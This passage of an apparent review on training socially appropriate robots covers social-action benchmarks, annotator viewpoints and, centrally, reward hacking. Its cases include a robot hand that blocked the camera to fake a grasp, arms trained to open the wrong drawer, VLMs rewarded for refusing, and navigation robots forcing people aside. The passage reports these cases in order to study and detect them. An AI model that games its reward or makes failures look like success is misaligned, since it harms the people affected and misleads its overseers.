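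*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looks for the missing information inside the model. In grid worlds described in text, again with no social content, the researchers used probes to estimate what a model believed about its situation, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from behaviour, to estimate how it valued its options. The model often represented the relevant information more reliably than it acted on it. Some failures therefore seem to occur because the model doesn't use information it has, and labelled judgements don't train it to do so.

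### Choosing one's own action

A robot among people also has to work out which of the actions in front of it are open to it. Jung and colleagues' EgoGapBench, the benchmark with the baseball umpire, tests only this. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the untrained models, at 66.1 per cent. It scored 94.3 per cent when the right answer was passive, such as watching or listening, but only 50.9 per cent when the right answer was to do something. The one person tested answered a subset of the questions and scored above 93 per cent on both kinds.

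The models' usual mistake was to pick what someone else in the picture was already doing. GPT-4o did so on 73.0 per cent of the questions with four options. Telling models not to choose another person's action helped, but they still scored far below humans.

Understanding the scene is evidently a separate skill. General first-person training made five models worse at this benchmark but barely changed their average score on EgoThink, a test of scene understanding (0.606 before and 0.603 after). This benchmark's questions are about roles, not manners, but a robot that mistakes its role will also apply the wrong norms.

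Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SocialCoAct*, tested how well models choose gestures for a humanoid robot in conversation. Their 423 multiple-choice questions use first-person recordings of groups of people. Some ask what is going on, some ask what a speaker intends, and the rest give the robot's reply and ask which gestures should accompany which words. Most of the stronger models did worst on the gestures:

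| Model | What is going on | Speaker's intention | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 81.1 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.4 | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.8 | 81.1 | 72.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.6 | 47.4 | 53.1 |

Part of the drop may come from the labels. Three annotators chose from 23 types of gesture and the majority choice became the label, so some questions probably have more than one reasonable answer. There is no human score to show how high a model could score. The pictures also add little for some models on the gesture questions. A small Qwen model scored 43.9 per cent from the transcript alone and 45.2 per cent with the pictures.

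Ma and colleagues also connected a planner to a humanoid robot. In all ten runs, it produced a spoken reply and a gesture that the robot could carry out, but nobody assessed whether the gesture suited the occasion. Processing took about 7.6 seconds, which is slow for a gesture in conversation. Letting a model reason at length before answering adds to the delay. Doing so raised one small model's overall score on the questions from 56.0 to 73.1 per cent, but made it 20 times slower.

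In AIRIS, a test by Zhou and colleagues, models see a video only up to the moment of the question. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 93.6 per cent on noticing social cues, such as where someone is looking or pointing. But when the video did not yet show what a person wanted, it guessed 42 per cent of the time instead of answering that the evidence was insufficient. A robot that guessed like this would fetch someone's coat because they had glanced at the door. Longer reasoning did not reliably help here. It made no difference to one Qwen model and lowered another's score by 6.4 points.

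The best score for getting the whole reaction right was 14.7 per cent, and even that may overstate how well the model acts. Several models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, scored exactly 14.4 per cent on the whole reaction and 0.126 on the separate measure of whether they stepped in at the right times. A model that never stepped in would get both scores if 14.4 per cent of the episodes called for no action, because a model that does nothing has nothing else to get wrong. In that case, the best model barely improved on doing nothing. HY-Embodied-VLM-1.0 had the highest average over the separate parts of the decision but got all of them right only 2.8 per cent of the time.

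### How far the results reach

All three of these first-person tests offer the model a list of options, so *NormAct* comes closest of the four to testing action. Its robot moves through clean simulated rooms with numbered objects, and each command covers a whole step, such as taking the mop. A real robot would also have to grasp the mop, and might have to remember an hour later where it came from. The researchers ran each scene once per condition, so the results don't show how consistently a planner behaves.

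The designers also decided what the norms were. Nobody who might live with the robot judged the plans, and the researchers warn against treating the norms as universal. Several are norms for people, since the agent gets hungry, eats bread and is supposed to wash the bowl. Every scene also has a norm that applies, so a planner that always asked permission, even for things its owner had told it to take, would not be penalised for asking needlessly. Adding scenes that look similar but call for no special care would show whether a planner had learned when a norm applies.

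Newer models have replaced all three planners. Zhou and colleagues tested some of these newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which got the whole reaction right in 12.8 per cent of cases. This suggests that putting a whole reaction together is still difficult, but it doesn't show how often a newer model would put the mop back.

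## How can an agent score well and still behave unacceptably?

Training an agent on a score makes it better at whatever raises the score, which may not be what its developers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, illustrates this form of Goodhart's law with the game NetHack. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which also rises when they kill monsters or collect gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of going deeper.

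Reward hacking is earning a high reward through behaviour that the reward's designers did not intend to encourage. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

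Neither game has social content, but both show how reward hacking differs from ordinary failure. A robot that bumps into someone because it steers badly loses reward, so training tends to correct the steering. Training reinforces reward hacking because the behaviour earns reward, and the developer's figures show an improvement.

### The hand in front of the ball

The best-known case in robotics comes from work by Christiano and colleagues in which people compared short clips of behaviour. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. The people saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. People preferred these clips, so the reward model learned to score them highly and the policy learned to produce more of them.

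The policy didn't need a concept of deception to learn this. Suppose that early in training the hand grasped the ball in one attempt out of 1,000 and happened to cover it in 20. If people couldn't tell the two apart, 20 of the 21 attempts they approved would be false grasps. Covering the ball is also easier to repeat than grasping it.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human judges perceive depth. They left the learning method unchanged. The fix depended on someone noticing what the hand was doing. OpenAI published no figures on how often the hand did this, so the episode shows only that it can happen.

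More annotators would not have helped, because all of them would have seen the same view. They might even have agreed unanimously, which would have made the label look especially reliable. Liang and colleagues found that reward models that score video share this weakness.

### A judge that is too easily satisfied

A reward model can also score an event too highly even when its input covers the whole event. Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on videos of real robots doing manipulation tasks, none with social content. Human evaluators had scored each attempt from 0 to 100. ReWind was trained on successful recordings and on distorted copies that stood in for failures. GVL prompts a general VLM, here GPT-5 from 2025, to reason about the frames before scoring them. Dopamine is a VLM fine-tuned on automatically generated progress labels.

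The researchers took pairs of attempts that people had scored differently and checked whether each model ranked them the same way. Guessing would be right half the time. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of the pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

Attempts at hard tasks resemble each other more, which may explain part of this fall. Two attempts that people scored 10 and 15 are harder to rank than a success and a failure. The figures also don't show whether the models are too generous or too harsh, since either error could produce equally bad rankings. The evidence that they are too generous comes from individual videos. In one, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores from all three models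 kept rising as the lid approached the table.

Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data, and tested a remedy by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8 per cent on picking, placing, pushing and pulling. Videos weren't enough for pouring and tool use, but accuracy on those tasks rose by about 10 per cent when the prompt also showed how the score should change from moment to moment during a failure. The researchers got these example scores by having GVL score the same pair of attempts ten times and keeping a scoring that matched the human preference.

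Even if the improvement is ten percentage points, GVL would still put more than a quarter of the tool-use pairs in the wrong order. The failure descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks, so the test shows what helps when developers already know how robots fail at a task. The researchers also didn't train a policy using the improved scores.

If the result carries over to social behaviour, giving a reward model a written list of rude acts will not make it much stricter, and developers will need recordings of such acts. These are harder to collect than recordings of failed grasps because someone has to be treated rudely. Simulations and drawings like those in *SocNav1* avoid this problem.

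### Success and failure can rise together

Training can spread bad behaviour even when the reward model doesn't prefer it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, demonstrated this with two non-social tasks for a robot arm, opening a drawer and stacking a cube. In the drawer task, the arm had to open the middle drawer while the upper one was already partly open. The researchers counted a wrong-object failure when the arm failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer further open instead.

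They trained the arm in simulation using Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt. For comparison, they also trained it using the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm without further training. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each outcome.

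| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

In simulation, training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. When the simulator's record was the reward, only success clearly rose. The pattern was the same on the real robot, though the estimates were less precise. Policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than those trained on the simulator's record (95 per cent interval about 4 to 25 points). The 8-billion-parameter *RoboReward* model had a similar effect in simulation, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

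Developers normally check that the reward model can tell successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks, but its accuracy looked good because most failures were easy to recognise. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that Robometer scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Its accuracy was 0.850 on 512 attempts by the starting policy, but only 0.539 when they compared successes only with wrong-object failures.

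The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, which was 72 of 424. The other 352 were mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer scored 0.539 against the wrong-drawer failures and 0.914 against the others, so its overall score is $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$. Even if it had ranked every wrong-drawer attempt above every success, its overall score would have been about 0.76. A model of social appropriateness could look accurate in the same way if most of the bad examples in its test set were obvious ones, such as collisions.

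### Why training spreads behaviour that scores second best

The training objective from the vacuuming example, with its penalty for leaving the starting policy, also explains how both outcomes can rise. Group the robot's attempts into kinds of behaviour. Let $p_0(c)$ be the share of attempts of kind $c$ before training, $p(c)$ the share afterwards, and $r(c)$ the score. Training tries to maximise

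$$\sum_c p(c)\,r(c) \;-\; \beta \sum_c p(c) \ln\frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)}$$

where the shares must add up to 1. Increasing $p(c)$ slightly changes this total at the rate

$$r(c) - \beta \ln\frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)} - \beta$$

At the best mix, this rate must be the same for every kind of behaviour. Otherwise, moving some attempts from a kind with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total. Setting the rates equal and solving for $p(c)$ gives

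$$p(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r(c)/\beta}}{\sum_j p_0(j)\,e^{r(j)/\beta}}$$

The new frequency is therefore proportional to the old frequency times $e^{r(c)/\beta}$. The denominator only makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a robot has to carry a drink across a crowded room. It delivers the drink politely in 20 per cent of attempts, takes a rude shortcut between people who are talking in 15 per cent, and stalls in 65 per cent. A reward model gives polite delivery 0.9, the shortcut 0.8 and stalling 0.2. It ranks the three correctly, but its scores depend mostly on whether the drink arrives. The table shows how often each behaviour occurs after ideal training with different penalties, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

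| Value of $\beta$ | Polite | Rude shortcut | Stalling | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 65% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 30% | 21% | 49% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 25% | 33% | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 59% | 30% | 12% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 22% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 91% | 9% | less than 0.1% | 0.89 |

At $\beta = 0.25$, politeness has almost tripled, but rudeness has also doubled, even though the reward model prefers politeness. Both have displaced stalling. As optimisation gets stronger, a behaviour spreads as long as it scores above the current average. The rude shortcut scores 0.8, far above the starting average of 0.43, so it begins to decline only when the average passes 0.8, at $\beta$ just below 0.25.

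Optimising harder reduces rudeness in this example, to about 9 per cent at $\beta = 0.05$, only because politeness scores slightly higher. If the two scores were swapped, politeness would rise from 20 to 41 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$, then fall to 15 per cent at $\beta = 0.05$, where rudeness would reach 85 per cent. Luo and colleagues observed this kind of collapse in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steer its movements. With one training method, the policy settled on the highest-scoring sequences, wrong-object failures came to dominate and success fell.

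The rule is exact only for an ideal optimiser. It doesn't cover behaviour that the starting policy never shows, but real training can create such behaviour. Luo and colleagues compared predicted and measured changes in 26 settings, using restricted versions of their tasks, and found rank correlations of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. For full training, they treat the rule as a first approximation that gives the direction of change.

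### Checking a reward before using it

A developer can apply the rule before training because it depends only on the starting policy's behaviour. Luo and colleagues run the starting policy once, label each attempt by its outcome and score all the attempts with the reward model. They reject the reward if attempts with the bad outcome score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and all attempts averaged 0.32, so the check correctly predicted that these failures would spread. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, which is few enough for people to label the videos by hand.

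In the stacking task, a harder test, the arm had to place a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mostly replaced correct ones. Robometer scored stacks of the cube in one position higher than stacks of the cube in the other, so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common only when a near-red decoy was in the higher-scoring position. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell from 18 per cent to zero in the other two.

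The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and the developer has to decide in advance which bad outcome to look for and which attempts it could replace. For the robot carrying a drink, a developer who labelled attempts only as "delivered" or "not delivered" would have missed the shortcut. Labelling the shortcut separately would have shown that its score of 0.8 was well above the average.

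Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without using labels. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final state, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. A wrong drawer then looked untouched, so opening it earned little reward. Trained this way, the arm succeeded in 31.3 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.0 per cent, almost the same as with the simulator's record. The real robot opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials. Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help.

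This repair removes credit for acting on the wrong thing. It would not penalise the robot that cuts between two people, because the drink still arrives. Returning the people to their original positions would even remove the evidence that they had to move.

### Rewards that favour refusing or naming the right objects

Some rewards are so crude that an agent can score well by doing nothing. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The study used no robot, and its rewards did not measure social appropriateness. The simplest reward was based only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a check for words describing what the image showed. A much larger VLM then judged how many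 of the answers were reward hacking. The table gives the percentages for clear-cut images.

| What the reward checked | Model with 2 billion parameters | Model with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | 42.6 | 18.3 |
| Form and reference answer | 25.5 | 11.9 |
| Form, reference answer and words about the image | 27.7 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but size did not make up for a bad reward. Under the simplest reward, 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. Ambiguous images raised the small model's hacking rate from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent. Training on social judgements may have the same problem, because many social cases are ambiguous.

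Checking for visual evidence made things slightly worse, because a model could earn the extra reward by naming objects without basing its answer on them. For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a VLM check the evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that an unreliable check is worse than none. But the kind of question changed along with the checker, so the difference may not be due to the checker alone. The final judge also came from the same model family as those in training, so it might share some of their mistakes.

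The researchers also checked whether training had created these failures or left old ones in place by looking separately at answers that earned more reward than the model's answers before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacking was more common among these answers than among all answers. A developer could do the same with a robot by having people review the episodes whose scores improved most.

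### Evidence from social rewards

The most directly relevant evidence on social behaviour comes from robots that move or ask for directions among simulated people. The table separates what researchers have observed from what the manipulation and image experiments only suggest.

| Behaviour | Why it could score well | Evidence in social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Making people step aside | The reward penalises closeness but not delay | Observed in simulation |
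| Asking people for help and ignoring the answer | The reward counts interactions | Observed in simulation |
| Doing less | A passive robot disturbs few people | Partly observed, as slower movement |
| Showing courtesy while still being rude | Polite words and gestures are easy to recognise | Inferred |
| Behaving well only in view of the camera | The judge scores only what the camera shows | Inferred |

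Developers wrote the rewards by hand in all the observed cases. No one appears to have published a case of a robot gaming a reward model trained on appropriateness labels.

The clearest example is in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020), which tested SARL, an existing policy for moving through crowds. SARL's reward favoured reaching the goal and penalised collisions and coming within 20 centimetres of anyone. SARL learned that the simulated people would avoid it, so it headed straight for its goal. The people took an average of 10.7 seconds to reach their own goals, compared with 9.1 seconds when they couldn't see the robot and so never moved out of its way.

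The researchers gave their own robot an extra reward for leaving people free to influence where they went next. It took 10.9 seconds to reach its goal, slightly longer than SARL's 10.6, but people's average time fell back to 9.1 seconds. Both robots reached the goal in 99 per cent of tests and came uncomfortably close to someone at a rate of 3 per cent, so the usual measures did not separate them. But when 30 people steered one of the simulated pedestrians and rated the robots, the one with the extra reward received the highest ratings.

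Developers have known for years that a robot can earn a high reward by forcing everyone to yield. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) prevented this by making the simulated people blind to the robot, and *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) took the same precaution. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) found that policies trained among people who stepped aside collided in 49.5 per cent of tests when people did not react, compared with 2.9 per cent for policies trained among unreactive people.

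The precaution also has a social drawback. In tests by van der Heiden and colleagues, a robot trained among people who couldn't see it took long detours and began moving away before the person had started walking. Its median rating was about the same as SARL's.

*Can a Robot Trust You?* (2020) describes a robot that could ask people for directions. When rewarded for interacting with people, it did so but ignored their guidance. The researchers then rewarded it for following guidance, and it followed people blindly. Finally, they penalised it for trusting people more or less than they deserved. Each version of the reward produced the behaviour it measured, but not another behaviour the researchers had assumed would come with it.

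Evidence of a drift towards inaction is weaker. *EmoBipedNav* (2025) trained a walking robot with a penalty of 0.1 for entering someone's discomfort zone. When the researchers tried larger penalties, such as 0.6, the robot intruded less but moved more cautiously and took longer. To discourage such caution, they also applied only one penalty per step, however many zones the robot had entered. That could create another loophole, because a robot already too close to one person could crowd a second without further penalty.

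A flawed benchmark can produce misleading scores even without reward hacking. Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, found that robots in a common simulator could leave the test area, go around the crowd and still be counted as successful. This happened in 16.1 per cent of the successful runs by CrowdNav++, a learned policy, and in 31.8 per cent of those by ORCA, which follows fixed rules and has no reward to hack. When the researchers added walls and retrained CrowdNav++, its success rate was about 74.5 per cent, compared with the 87.0 per cent reported without walls. Real pedestrians might be happy for a robot to go around them, but such a run provides little evidence of how it behaves among people.

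An agent can also exploit a reward learned from human preferences, as the hand in front of the ball did. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) states that learning from people's preferences avoids reward exploitation because nobody has to write the reward by hand. This removes the errors in a handwritten formula, but a learned model can have errors too.

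Yu and colleagues tested whether their text-based conversational agent had hacked its reward. They concluded that it had not, because its gains held up with different partners and evaluators and when people judged the conversations. This is good evidence against tricks that work on only one judge, but these checks would not reveal behaviour that, like the hand's, misleads people as well as models. By contrast, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that language models trained with reinforcement learning found strategies that formally complied with social rules but defeated their purpose.

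A robot could appear courteous while still being rude, for example by saying "excuse me" and then pushing between two people who are talking. Annotators might rate this below waiting but well above stalling, and the reweighting rule would then make it more common. A robot could also learn to slow down only where a camera can see it. For SN26, the learned score for whole journeys, raters watched from above, so a robot that beeped loudly at everyone in its way would probably not have lost points.

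Researchers could test for such behaviour in *SocNavGym* (2023), a simulator that can use a discomfort score learned from human ratings as part of the reward. They could train a policy to improve this score and separately measure how long the robot delays people. If the score improved while the delays grew, that would be direct evidence that the policy was hacking a learned social reward.

### Choosing a remedy

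The right remedy depends on why the bad behaviour scores well. If the judge can't see the behaviour, it helps to improve the view but not to collect more labels from the same one. If people can see it but the reward model can't recognise it, the model has to be trained on examples of it. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task, three-quarters from policies they had trained during development. They then multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's estimate of success. Training on this product raised a different policy's success rate from 23 per cent to about 39 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for Robometer alone. It also didn't clearly increase how often the arm opened the wrong drawer.

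Optimising more gently limits the damage but does not prevent it. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures had already risen at the first checkpoint and kept growing as the policy moved away from its starting point. Tian and colleagues also discuss having the reward model output an uncertainty estimate, but they argue that this is hard to calibrate without examples of bad behaviour. Another proposal they discuss is to write constraints that a program can check, which works better for a rule such as staying out of a particular bedroom than for one about interrupting people at a bad moment.

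Whatever the remedy, the developer needs to measure something the reward doesn't include. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's record of which drawer had moved, and van der Heiden and colleagues used the time people took to reach their goals. For a home robot, the measure could be how often people have to step aside, or whether they still ask the robot for help after a month. If the developer later adds this measure to the reward, it becomes a target too, and the developer will need another measure to check the robot's behaviour.

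## Do annotators judge as the people who meet the robot do?

Someone late for a train meets a cleaning robot coming the other way down a station corridor. An annotator might see the same encounter as a ten-second clip filmed from above, one of dozens to rate that afternoon. The annotator sees both paths at once, hears nothing and can take as long as they like. The traveller, who never agreed to judge robots as the annotator did, hears the machine, has about a second to decide which way to step, and may miss the train if they choose badly. For a ticket inspector who meets the robot every day, behaviour that seems harmless once can become infuriating by the end of the month, or barely noticeable.

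For training, these differences matter most when they change how people rank the robot's possible actions. If the people who meet the robot rate every action lower than annotators do by the same amount, its choices will change only if the developer has set a minimum score for acting.

### One path from three viewpoints

In *Point of View*, Agrawal and colleagues changed only the viewpoint. They had 24 people in virtual reality (VR) watch a robot drive past two groups of pedestrians walking towards each other. Participants saw each path from above, through the eyes of the pedestrian the robot passed most closely (at 0.95 metres), and through the eyes of one farther away (at 2.53 metres). They then used seven-point scales to rate the robot's sociability, with words such as "warm" and "friendly", and its disturbance, with words such as "scary" and "creepy".

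People found the robot more disturbing when they saw it from close by than from above (p = 0.036, with an effect size of about 0.45, or a little under half a standard deviation). Disturbance averaged 2.74 from close by, 2.26 from above and 2.23 from farther off. The ratings from above therefore almost matched those from the viewpoint of the pedestrian whom the robot affected less. None of the averages was high, but a developer who collects labels from above may underestimate how much the robot disturbs the pedestrian close to it.

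Sociability ratings did not differ significantly between the close and overhead views (p = 0.21). However, that comparison pools three versions of the robot's behaviour: a path from a conventional planner, a path from a planner trained by reinforcement learning, and the learned path with a nod at the participant. The table gives the average ratings.

| Behaviour | From above | Close by | Farther off |
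|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 3.90 | 3.15 | 3.96 |
| Learned policy | 3.99 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Learned policy with a nod | 3.99 | 4.48 | 4.71 |

The robot seemed less sociable from close by than from above when it didn't nod, and more sociable when it did, so the differences partly cancel out in the pooled average. The study didn't test the two differences separately, and the lack of a significant difference overall is weak evidence that people can judge a robot's sociability from above.

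The nod raised sociability by almost a point for the pedestrian close by (p = 0.023, effect size 0.66) and by 0.71 for the one farther off (p = 0.047, effect size 0.46). Agrawal and colleagues did not correct these p-values for the number of comparisons, and they describe the second result as not significant although it falls just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Correcting across the three follow-up tests of sociability would raise the p-value for the close pedestrian to about 0.034, and correcting across all six follow-up tests would raise it to 0.068. The robot also slowed to 60 per cent of its normal speed while it nodded, so people may have liked the slowing as much as the nod. Neither the nod nor the slowing made the robot significantly less disturbing.

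When raters saw the robot from above, its nod made no difference to their average rating, perhaps because it was hard to see. A reward model trained on these ratings would therefore not reward the nod, even though people in the robot's path seem to have appreciated it.

### The same choices in a headset and on a screen

De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, collected pairwise comparisons of the kind that preference learning uses. They showed 31 people 25 pairs of robot journeys past a standing person. Everyone judged the same pairs in VR, on video from above and on first-person video from the standing person's position. People's choices in VR matched their own choices on the overhead video 69.2 per cent of the time and on the first-person video 68.6 per cent of the time. Their choices on the two videos matched each other 67.0 per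 cent of the time.

The view might explain little of this inconsistency, though the figures look poor when guessing would give 50 per cent. People don't always agree with themselves, and the study never repeated a pair within the same view. If everyone chose their usual favourite 81 per cent of the time in every view, two rounds would match only 69 per cent of the time.

When people chose differently on overhead video than in VR, they tended to choose shorter, straighter routes on video, which sometimes took the robot closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test this tendency for statistical significance, but they trained a policy on the choices from each view. The robot's closest distance to the person averaged 1.33 metres with the policy trained on VR choices, 1.20 metres with the one trained on video choices, and 1.25 metres with one trained without human preferences. The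 robot therefore passed slightly closer when trained on video choices than when trained without preferences, but a difference of a few centimetres could be due to chance in training, as the study reports only one policy per view.

Video filmed from the person's position did not reproduce the VR result. The policy trained on this first-person video took longer routes than the others, averaging 5.4 metres rather than 4.9. A flat video that follows the robot gives a poor sense of distance, and participants reported understanding the space more clearly in VR than in first-person video.

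### With the robot in the room

Researchers have compared video with live robots for at least twenty years. For *Methodological Issues in HRI* (2006), Woods, Dautenhahn and colleagues had a robot bring snacks to 42 people in a rented flat, approaching from different directions. The same people also rated films of these approaches. The average comfort ratings out of 5 for someone standing with their back to a wall were as follows.

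| Approach | Live | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the front | 3.33 | 3.62 |
| From the front left | 4.05 | 4.14 |
| From the front right | 4.19 | 4.29 |

The order is the same, and the slightly lower live ratings did not differ significantly from the video ones, which is the kind of agreement that training needs. The agreement may be somewhat inflated, because people who rated both versions could repeat their earlier answers. Efficiency ratings agreed less well. On video, people seated at a table considered approaches from the front more efficient than approaches from behind, but they had no clear preference live. The researchers' pilot study, *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, also found moderate to high agreement, but warned against treating video as a replacement for live trials.

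Later results are mixed. Wong, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of scenario media on human-robot interaction evaluation*, found that several aspects of people's acceptance of a robot depended on whether they read about it, watched it on video or met it. In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021), participants watched an actor talk to a humanoid robot for about four and a half minutes, either live, in VR, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. How they watched made no significant difference to how eerie or likable they found the robot, or to whether they would buy one. With about 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences. More importantly, even the people in the room only watched, and the robot never spoke to them or got in their way.

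*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared interacting with a robot to watching the interaction on video. Forty people, each wearing a chest camera, followed a real robot around a laboratory and then worked with it on a picture task. Another 40 watched the recordings. Two more groups of 40 did the same with a simulated robot. In the first task, people who watched the real robot on video rated it more competent than those who followed it did (5.05 against 4.65 out of 7). People who used or watched the simulation rated the robot's understanding of people higher than those who met the real robot did.

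Discomfort did not differ significantly in either task, but people who met the robot rated theirs at only about 2 out of 7. The study therefore can't show whether video labels would capture stronger discomfort. The recordings also had no sound, which removed one likely source of annoyance. The groups may have differed in other ways too, because Tsoi and colleagues recruited the live participants through flyers and word of mouth, and everyone else through an online platform.

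The best agreement between people who watch a robot on video and people who meet it comes from *Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which used videos designed to match a particular place. The researchers filmed a four-legged robot at the entrance to a building from the viewpoint of someone walking up to it. In different versions, the robot waited silently, turned its head towards the person, asked for help with the door, or both turned its head and asked. They showed the videos to 385 people online, then repeated the two most different versions live with 26 people at the same door. Both groups rated the robot that turned its head and asked for help as more socially intelligent than the silent one, at 3.83 against 3.15 out of 5 online and 3.95 against 3.43 live.

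People's predictions of their own behaviour were less accurate. Online participants rated how far they agreed that the person in the video had responded as they would have, which the researchers used as a measure of willingness to help. The average was 4.38 out of 5 for the robot that asked and 3.37 for the silent one, so people leaned towards helping both. At the real door, 11 of 13 people helped the robot that asked, but only one of 13 helped the silent robot. The online answers ranked the two behaviours correctly but greatly overstated people's willingness to help the silent robot. People at the door may not have realised that it needed help.

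### People who didn't volunteer

The people at that door knew they were in a study and where they were supposed to walk. Researchers can instead stop real passers-by after an ordinary encounter with a robot and question them, which Agrawal and colleagues call an intercept study. They cite one by Babel, Kraus and Baumann, who asked pedestrians at a train station about their trust in and acceptance of a cleaning robot. Agrawal and colleagues note that such studies have not yet compared different ways of moving through a crowd. Anyone training a policy needs that comparison to know which path people preferred, as well as whether they accepted the robot.

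Questioning people on the spot has its own bias. Someone running for a train is more likely to mind the robot and less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Suppose a robot annoys 30 of 100 passers-by, and one in five of the annoyed people answers, compared with three in five of the others. The researchers will hear from 6 annoyed people and 42 others, so the robot will seem to annoy 12.5 per cent of people instead of 30.

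*In the Wild HRI Scenario* describes a robot that approached people in their offices without warning. Thirteen people refused to interact with it. One put his headphones back on. Another person, who was very busy, came to the researchers' office to ask whether she had to take part. In one office, people were very angry to find the robot in their doorway. Ratings from people who completed the interaction would leave out all of these reactions. An annotator looking at a picture of a robot at an office door couldn't tell whether anyone was expecting it.

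A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. For *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall* (2022), Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues put up a notice saying that they were recording an experiment and that people could ask to have their data removed. Nobody asked, which may mean that nobody objected, but shoppers who did object may not have read the notice or taken the trouble to ask.

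People who volunteer for robot studies may also be unusually comfortable with robots. In the viewpoint study, participants who felt more anxious about interacting with robots rated the robot as less sociable, and this anxiety accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in their ratings. That figure is imprecise because the study had 24 participants. But if anxious people tend to avoid such studies, ratings from both annotators and laboratory participants will overstate how welcome robots are.

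### Human norms and robot bodies

Even a perfect record of what people expect of each other may not describe what they expect of a robot. Malle and colleagues define a norm by the community, the context, the action, how strongly people demand the action, and how many of them comply. The definition includes who performs the action only as part of the context. The pictures they used to collect norms showed a person in a role, such as a waitress in a restaurant. If a robot takes over the role, people may demand the same action more strongly, less strongly or not at all. The share of robots that comply also has no meaning in a restaurant that has never had a robot. EgoNormia's labels for first-person video have the same limitation.

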